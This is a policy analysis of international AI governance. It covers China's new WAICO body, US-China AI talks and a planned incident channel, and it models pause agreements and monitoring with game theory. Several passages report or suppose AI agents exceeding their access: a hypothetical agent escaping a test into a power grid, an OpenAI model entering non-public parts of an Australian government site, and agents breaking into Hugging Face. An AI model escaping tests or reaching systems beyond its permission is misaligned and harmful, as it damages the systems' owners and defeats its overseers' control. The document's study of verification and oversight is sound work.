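WAICO has two main organs. A Council takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. SESEC sums up the work in three priorities:

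1. Training and joint research, along with exchanges on policy and wider access to AI services.
2. Matching supply with demand, so that countries that need AI can find partners and technology, including open-source models.
3. Support for the UN, mainly by helping to carry out its Global Digital Compact of 2024 and its development goals.

The RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, gives a more technical list of the organisation's aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). They include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, supporting open-source software and promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI.

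SESEC, the RCC and China's foreign ministry don't mention any power for WAICO to monitor, inspect or restrict, or any duty on members to report on their own models. The ministry would have had good reason to mention such a power if it wanted to present WAICO as a serious overseer. WAICO belongs at the third level of oversight, with the bodies that write standards and provide training.

The Council could in principle set up a working group on dangerous capabilities, or write safety standards for members to enforce at home. How easily it could do either depends on its voting rules and who pays for the Secretariat, but SESEC's description does not include these details. These terms mattered a great deal at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier. China has about 26 per cent of the votes there, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need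 75 per cent. Britain, France and Germany joined anyway, against American advice, because the bank offered contracts and had rules they recognised.

Caixin Global describes WAICO as independent and outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO therefore does not answer to the General Assembly, and countries that do not join have no say in its rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres nevertheless called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

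In the Shanghai speech, Guterres also urged countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable. If WAICO organised this mutual recognition, it would play a role like ICAO's in aviation. However, it would need members that can test advanced models, and few besides China currently can.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing and spoke about both control and access. On control, he repeated the 2023 principle that AI must always remain under human control. He also promised that China would balance development with security and, in Caixin Global's summary, keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" by improving its laws, policies, technical standards and ethical guidelines. These are domestic measures that fit the rules Chinese regulators have been writing since 2021, and they don't involve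 anyone outside China checking its work.

Xi was more pointed about access to AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes his call to "oppose the practice of overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, and of putting one country's security above that of others. He said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", not a solo by a single country. These remarks were an attack on American export controls, yet three months later Beijing proposed AI export controls of its own. It evidently accepts that some AI, at least its own, is too sensitive to share freely.

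The speech also contained specific offers to developing countries:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years
- access for 30 countries to Mazu, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather
- centres for applying AI, run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations

The training offer is modest, averaging about seven places a year for each of the G77's 134 members. Chinese companies' free open-weight models are probably far more useful to these countries. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the conference, and Guterres praised China's open-source work as valuable for the world.

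The two halves of the speech are harder to reconcile than Xi suggested. Keeping AI under human control may require withholding the most dangerous models or limiting who can get the chips to train them. A government that treats every limit on sharing as an abuse of the national security argument would have trouble agreeing to such measures. Beijing could resolve the conflict by accepting limits that apply equally to all countries and rejecting those that single out China. Xi's speech doesn't rule this out, and it would match China's behaviour on chemical weapons.

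### Who stayed out

No member of the G7 or the EU is on SESEC's list, and neither South Korea nor Australia is on it. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand did not sign. Even BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China is the strongest member, is divided. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran joined China in WAICO, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

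The absent countries probably had different reasons. The United States opposes global governance of AI and treats China as its main competitor. Its allies have security ties to protect, and the Europeans already have their own AI law and standards bodies. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. OECD members have less need of Chinese training courses. India has a border dispute with China and wants to speak for the developing world itself.

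George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India, none of which is on SESEC's list of WAICO members. The comparison shows how countries are divided but is of little use for understanding oversight, because Pax Silica is about securing chips and minerals and, like WAICO, does not supervise AI.

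Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya are on the WAICO list. Kenya also helped found the network of safety institutes, so a country can work with both groups. Serbia and Georgia joined WAICO although both are EU candidates. These overlaps make WAICO look less like an alliance than its lack of Western members would suggest, and for most members it is one more source of technology.

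### How much power China has accepted

| Body or text | Year | China's part | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | Author | None specified: asks for an institution under the UN |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Signed | Talks |
| International AI Safety Report | From 2024 | Sent an expert | Scientific panel |
| American-led UN resolution | 2024 | Co-sponsored | Talks |
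| Chinese-led UN resolution | 2024 | Led | Talks, with a call for training |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Not a founding member | Standards for testing |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 2025 | Author | Standards and training, as proposals |
| UN scientific panel | 2025 | Supported, with two experts | Scientific panel |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2025 | Supported | Talks |
| WAICO | 2026 | Founder and host | Standards and training |

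No AI inspectorate exists, so China has not refused to join one. The most relevant gap is the testing network, the only body in the table whose members routinely examine frontier models. It began without China, which publishes the strongest open-weight models. If China had been invited, either answer would have revealed something about its intentions.

### An honest effort or a Chinese bloc?

This record can be read favourably. From 2023 to 2026, China consistently called for human control, a voice for developing countries and a central role for the UN. It also put resources into an organisation with a treaty, a headquarters and a staff, rather than only issuing declarations. If the UN was too slow and the United States would vote against even a panel of scientists, founding a new body was a reasonable way to start. Standards and training also give governments the people and shared methods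 that stricter oversight would need later.

A sceptic could reply that China has pursued its own advantage just as consistently. It opposed restrictions on technology in every text from 2023 to 2026, and it has gained from every body that spreads Chinese models and standards. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes Chinese commentary that uses WAICO against the US in the dispute over chips, by saying the world must choose between an open, inclusive path through WAICO and an American path of export controls.

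The members' own requests support the sceptic. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, though he also said that governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. But most of these governments worry more about their own lack of access to AI than about excessive development elsewhere. If they have real influence in the Council, they will probably push it to focus on access, whatever Beijing wants.

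China is the only WAICO member whose companies build models near the frontier, so a WAICO inspectorate would in practice inspect only China, the organisation's founder and host. WAICO offers its members technology, as the IAEA does, but unlike the IAEA it requires no safeguards in return. It could add them, for instance by requiring safety tests for powerful models that members receive through its programmes, but that would slow the spread of Chinese AI.

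The evidence supports the sceptic about what WAICO is today and leaves open what China might do in a body that included the United States. An organisation can serve China's influence and still do useful work on safety, as the American-led institutions of the 1940s and 1950s served American influence. The following conduct would help to show which purpose matters more to Beijing:

1. **The first standards.** China could propose common tests for cyber attacks, help with weapons or resistance to shutdown. If WAICO's early standards instead deal only with making systems compatible, above all with Chinese chips and software, the sceptic's case gets stronger. TC260 has already called for common norms on catastrophic risks and named WAICO as a platform, so the proposal would need no change of policy.
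2. **China's own models.** Beijing could let experts from other countries test a model from Moonshot or Zhipu before release and publish what they found.
3. **Independence.** The other members might elect a leader whom China did not choose, or adopt a rule that Chinese companies disliked.
4. **Observers.** The Council can admit non-members as observers. An offer to the EU or the United States with access to technical work on safety would be more convincing than a general welcome.
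5. **The UN.** China could give the scientific panel data that its companies have not published. It might also do the reverse and argue that a subject belongs in Shanghai whenever the UN takes it up.

Early testing of Chinese models would be the most convincing sign that China wants more than influence, because it could delay releases and expose political filters. New standards and friendly invitations are easier to offer, and a government interested only in influence might offer them too.

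The absence of the United States makes China's offers hard to interpret. As long as China expects the United States to reject any global body with real powers, it can propose a strong one with little risk of being bound by it.

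## What have US-China talks on AI achieved, and would Washington accept oversight itself?

The United States has stayed out of most of the bodies that China supports, so the two governments deal with each other on AI mainly in direct talks. Since 2024, these have produced an agreement that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, a vaguer understanding about AI in other military operations, a regular dialogue, and a plan for a channel to communicate about incidents. They have not limited what any American or Chinese company may build. President Trump's administration supports the talks but rejects any global body with power over AI.

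### From Geneva to Busan

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team, with support from the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry (MIIT). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans came to manage AI's risks, while Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had been.

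The Americans also objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Beijing, and the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Biden left office before that round took place.

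The main result of this period was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, which affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva talks with leading to this statement, which would make the statement the talks' only concrete achievement.

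The commitment was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still rely on AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has a few minutes to decide. The statement provides no way to check compliance, and software in a nuclear command system would be among the hardest things for a rival to inspect. Neither leader was known to want a machine in charge of nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by making the promise.

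Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and mostly discussed trade. They agreed on a truce over tariffs and rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. The Chinese account listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with telephone fraud and infectious diseases, but the leaders set up no talks on it. By then the two governments had gone almost a year and a half without a formal discussion of AI risks.

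### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release, worried Chinese specialists as well as American ones. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the model in a May essay as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could bring other countries to an effective system of governance, according to a summary by AI Safety in China.

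Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May in a short statement about promoting AI's development and improving its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The statement gave no agenda.

The two governments seem to have wanted different things. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested before the summit that the two countries compete to be safest and "check brakes before setting off". Xie's suggestion could apply to how the leading companies behave, including American ones, while Bessent was talking about who else gets their models.

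Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would need about a month to decide which ministries to send. Before the talks began, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

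### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators led the talks when they finally began. On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Officials continued the discussions the next day. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which were in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

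The United States proposed that each government warn the other of any AI incident serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty-like agreement. The Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. Li said only that the talks were "not bad". The official Chinese account listed AI among the topics discussed but did not mention the American proposal.

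China accepted it within days. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
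| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated them together. The obvious difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the White House says both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. While Washington uses that term for AI in general, it is unlikely that either government would argue that an incident involving an ordinary model fell outside a channel for "super intelligence", but one could do so later. The difference shows that each government was writing for its own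 public, even in a three-sentence agreement.

American officials played down the result. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", and Trump intended to leave regulation unchanged. Shortly before, Trump had dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and together prevent the misuse of AI.

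One advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that the negotiators know each other, meet often, and have bosses with direct access to Xi and Trump. The Geneva talks, which were held separately, had no second round. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could stop talks about AI accidents, and the trade negotiators are not specialists in AI or military crises.

### Did the November exchange take place?

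Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It is unclear whether officials also held the planned session of the Dialogue. Bessent said in September that the next talks would be in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In early November he said that the leaders' meeting would advance the Dialogue. Press reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

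On the American side, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in that conversation that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they did, the agreement extends the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to conventional warfare, where armed forces actually use AI.

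It is unclear how far they extended it, because Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no major military operation starts without a human being involved. The first, stricter version would affect air defences and drones that pick their own targets, since people cannot approve every shot. The second would hardly affect anyone, because no government lets a computer launch a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

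Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would happen after an AI incident?

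The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it would work. Suppose an agent run by an American company escaped from a test and got into the control system of a Chinese power company. A warning would help only if several things happened:

1. The American company noticed the break-in and told its government.
2. An official in Washington judged it serious enough to report to Beijing.
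3. Someone in Beijing with authority to respond received the message at once.
4. Chinese officials believed that the break-in was an accident.
5. Both sides knew what to do next, such as stopping the agent and sharing the records needed to trace what it had done.

A government can share information about an AI incident only if it has been told about the incident. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but allows them 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger, which is far too slow for an incident involving an AI agent inside a power grid.

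The threshold for reporting an incident is harder to set. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. In June 2026, during training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a case might go unreported under a rule limited to national security threats, though Beijing would have wanted to know about it if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

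Officials also have reasons to keep quiet. If they warn the rival that a model has escaped, they reveal what the model can do and how its makers lost control of it. A low threshold for warnings would require more of these disclosures, but with a high one, officials might not use the channel until an incident was too large to hide.

Staffing is a problem for both governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with a role in frontier AI, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly in charge. China similarly divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army.

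China has also left calls unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Beijing could similarly come to believe that an AI channel permits American laboratories to be careless as long as they call afterwards.

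The other government might not believe even a prompt call. Each country's intelligence services break into the other's networks, so "our model did it by accident" would be a convenient excuse for espionage. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chinese investigators would probably need the company's logs before they accepted the explanation, and the company would be reluctant to hand them over.

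Chinese state media have published a more detailed agenda than either government. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, set out three aims for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two countries should agree on how to classify risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They should also settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third aim was to give more countries a voice. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September to deal with specifics.

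The demand for consequences is surprising because China has usually preferred arrangements without penalties, and a duty to report would apply to Chinese laboratories too. Yuyuan Tantian does not speak formally for the government, and it may have been referring mostly to American companies, whose accidents were in the news. But a reporting duty backed by consequences would go further than anything American officials have proposed in public.

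In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which partly addressed similar problems. Staff at the centres work around the clock and exchange notices in standard formats, mostly about routine matters such as missile tests. Regular use keeps the lines working and helps each side recognise an unusual message. China and the United States could likewise practise with minor AI incidents and drills. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, has suggested joint or parallel exercises of this kind.

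### The subject Washington keeps off the table

Greer said in New York that American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

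There is a good argument for keeping talks on AI risks separate from talks on chips. An incident channel that had to wait for a deal on chips might never exist, and a warning about a runaway agent would be useful whatever happens to Nvidia's sales. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping technical talks about a short list of risks separate from export controls and regulatory cooperation. It suggests that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

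American negotiators could fairly easily keep export controls out of a narrow agreement, such as one on a hotline, but they would find it hard to keep them out of an agreement on oversight. A limit on training would affect how many chips each country could usefully own, and an inspector would have to count them. China would then ask why it should reveal its chips to a country that uses such information to decide which ones to ban.

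### How Washington sees global oversight

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, after the Washington summit, he wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and dismissed the idea of "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

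This is a clearer refusal than any that China has given. It covers the UN scientific panel, which Washington voted against, as well as anything with inspectors. The administration distrusts international organisations and regulation of any kind, and it also has reasons specific to AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A global body would probably restrict American companies first, because they have the most capable models, and many of its members would be sympathetic to China.

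American companies do not have to submit to inspection at home either. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society calls it "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". An international inspectorate would therefore need powers over American laboratories that the order does not give American officials. Congress and the companies seem very unlikely to grant those powers to foreign inspectors before American ones.

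Yet Washington has accepted foreign inspectors when it wanted something from their government. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived near a private company's rocket plant in Utah for 13 years and monitored what left it. American inspectors did the same at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia. The treaty was a bargain between two countries, and no global organisation oversaw it, so Kratsios's objection to global governance does not rule out a similar bargain over AI.

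The Trump administration does not oppose verification as such. In September 2025, a day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. But the administration has shown less interest in checks on American AI than in using AI to check other countries' compliance.

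A bilateral agreement with mutual inspection therefore seems the strongest form of oversight that the United States might accept, and even that would require it to change its position. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he currently wants only minimal oversight. Bessent's public agenda is for the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release, which would let each government keep the results to itself.

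### Keeping powerful models from others

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors looks easy for Washington and Beijing to share. Neither government wants criminals to have a model that can shut down a hospital, and neither would have to stop building such models itself. The aim resembles that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers agreed that other countries should not have nuclear weapons.

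However, an agreement to stop criminals from obtaining capable models would mostly require China to change, because the simplest way to get one is to download an open-weight model, and the strongest of those are Chinese. The administration appears to have this in mind, since Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" in November and said that attackers were using them.

Beijing would have to restrict an industry that gives it influence in developing countries and join the United States in deciding who may have advanced AI, which would be awkward given its opposition to exclusive groups. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to closed American models for its banks and power companies, or a requirement that American companies protect their models from theft.

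Still, China has its own reasons to want some of the same things. Its hospitals and banks are as vulnerable to criminals as American ones, and the export controls it proposed in October would let officials hold back a dangerous model. The most promising version of Bessent's idea would apply one test to every model, open or closed, before release. Similarly, Abiri proposes that the next round of talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

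### Chinese conditions

Chinese specialists published several sets of conditions around Trump's visit to Beijing. AI Safety in China, which collected them, cautions that they are not official policy. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave the fullest version, with three principles:

- **Reciprocity.** The two countries should exchange information on safety incidents, methods of evaluating models and ways to detect deepfakes. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.
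- **Limited scope.** Talks should deal with serious risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Neither side should use safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
- **Openness.** A few technological powers should not turn the governance of AI into a closed club, and developing countries must have a part in it.

Of these, reciprocity is the easiest to satisfy on paper. The incident channel already applies to both countries in the same way. Reciprocity is harder in testing, because the American government's methods are more advanced and Chinese officials might see an exchange of methods as an invitation to adopt the American ones. CAISI presented its published evaluations of Chinese models in political terms, which has probably made an exchange more difficult.

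The condition on scope, a ban on citing safety to restrict open-source models or cloud services, would protect China's main route to foreign users and its access to rented American chips. It would also rule out most of what Washington means by keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Cai's own list of serious risks includes cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud. Open models can help with both, so the condition would need exceptions.

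Openness to other countries conflicts with the American preference for a deal between two governments. China has not consistently insisted on openness, since it declined the Seoul summit's text but later accepted human control of nuclear weapons in talks with Biden. Sun, the Tsinghua researcher, proposes a compromise in which the two countries agree first and then bring Britain, France, Russia and eventually the UN into the nuclear commitment. The same sequence could work for AI incidents.

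Other Chinese experts ask for less. Xiao considers a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and would start with narrow areas where both countries share a clear risk, such as safety evaluations, common terminology and incident reporting. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that the two countries should cooperate in this way while they compete. Much of this is close to what Brookings recommends and Bessent says he wants, so specialists in the two countries agree fairly well about the next step. They have published no comparable agreement about inspection or limits.

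### How far does China's answer depend on America's?

China's willingness to take part in the milder kinds of oversight hardly depends on America's. China backed the UN panel over American opposition and founded WAICO without the United States. It also accepted the incident channel soon after Washington proposed it, although Washington had excluded the subject China cared about most. Beijing evidently finds talks, research and standards useful in themselves.

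China would accept an inspectorate only if the United States did too. Almost every condition that Chinese officials and experts have stated requires American participation, because rules cannot bind both countries equally if one stays out. Chinese leaders will not open their largest data centres while American ones remain closed to them, and the United States would not open its own if China's were closed.

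An American offer to accept the same oversight would not be enough to secure China's cooperation. Even under an equal treaty, the party's censorship and the army's secrecy would remain reasons to keep inspectors out. The offer would mainly remove Beijing's best public excuse for refusing. Beijing would then have to defend its secrecy directly or negotiate where inspectors could go.

China's public position is also more conditional than the American one. Bessent says the United States cannot pause because China would not, which implies that a Chinese commitment might change the American position, but Kratsios rejects global governance of AI whatever China does. China says it wants rules that apply to everyone, and complains when they don't. Beijing gives up nothing by saying this as long as Washington keeps refusing, and its own refusal may be just as firm.

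With little risk, Washington could test China's willingness to cooperate by making a small, fully mutual offer. Each government might let the other's experts watch safety tests of one new model before its release, under rules that protected the model's parameters and training data. If China declined, American officials would have better evidence for their doubts, and if it agreed, the two countries would have a first trial of outside access to each other's frontier models. Neither government has publicly made such an offer.

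## What would an agreement need for both countries to keep it?

No court could force China or the United States to honour a limit on AI, so an agreement would last only while each government expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Each would also need to discover cheating by the other early enough to respond. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show how hard these conditions are to meet.

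### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose each country can either hold back its most advanced AI or race. The payoffs below come from Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, who uses them for a generic leader and follower. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| US races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

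If China holds back, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1.0 each, although both would have got 2.5 if they had held back.

The payoffs follow from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government. Strategic control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless only one of them races. A catastrophe destroys all of this value, and its probability is 10 per cent if neither country races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

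- both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- race alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- hold back alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter described a similar trap. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI research, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

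Now suppose that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two racing together, so that the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent in either case. The payoffs change:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| US races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too. This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither country gains by switching alone. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same.

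### Which beliefs matter

Whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its own AI would be if it raced alone. With the other values unchanged, it moves from the first to the second when it puts that risk above 34 per cent. Fear of the rival's AI does not have the same effect, so an American official who thinks Chinese laboratories are reckless and American ones careful still has strong reason to race.

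The choice also depends on the value of winning. If control were worth less than 2 instead of 4, each country would do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. A government that expects a lead of a few months to bring lasting dominance will set that value much higher.

Accidents can change such beliefs quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training and that developers might have to pace their progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But two months later, President Trump was still dismissing fears of AI as a conspiracy.

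Bessent's argument that the United States cannot pause alone is consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, proof that China was holding back could change American policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, that proof would only give the United States more reason to race, so an agreement would also need to make cheating leave a country worse off than complying.

### How a follower catches up

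In November 2026, Gan published a model of how long a pause could last in the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, both countries stop improving their best AI models but continue safety research. The follower, which is six months behind, may then resume work in secret.

1. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge spillover from the leader. Spillover closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.
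2. The leader is standing still, so the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes. It must cover the last stretch mostly through its own, slower research. For this reason it needs 12 months to catch up, not six.
3. The leader must discover the secret work and restart before the follower overtakes it. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.
4. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute from its first day, and catches up faster.

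A simplified version, in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, gives the catch-up time as

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap in ability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. More compute raises *a*, which reduces *T* even though *G* has not changed.

In the full model, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

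### The price of deterrence

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation to deter one. In the game, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. If *m* is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce, and *w* is the response window in months, the chance of a timely discovery is

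1 − e^(−*mw*)

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once this chance reaches about 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to keep the chance that high. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the required spending reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

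The table shows the last month in which both countries would keep a planned 36-month pause:

| Cost of monitoring | Leader can restart at once | Needs one month | Needs two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

The 31.8-month result partly reflects the pause's planned length, because after that date the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Assuming an immediate restart is also optimistic. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) warn that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, and officials would need time to argue over the evidence before acting on it.

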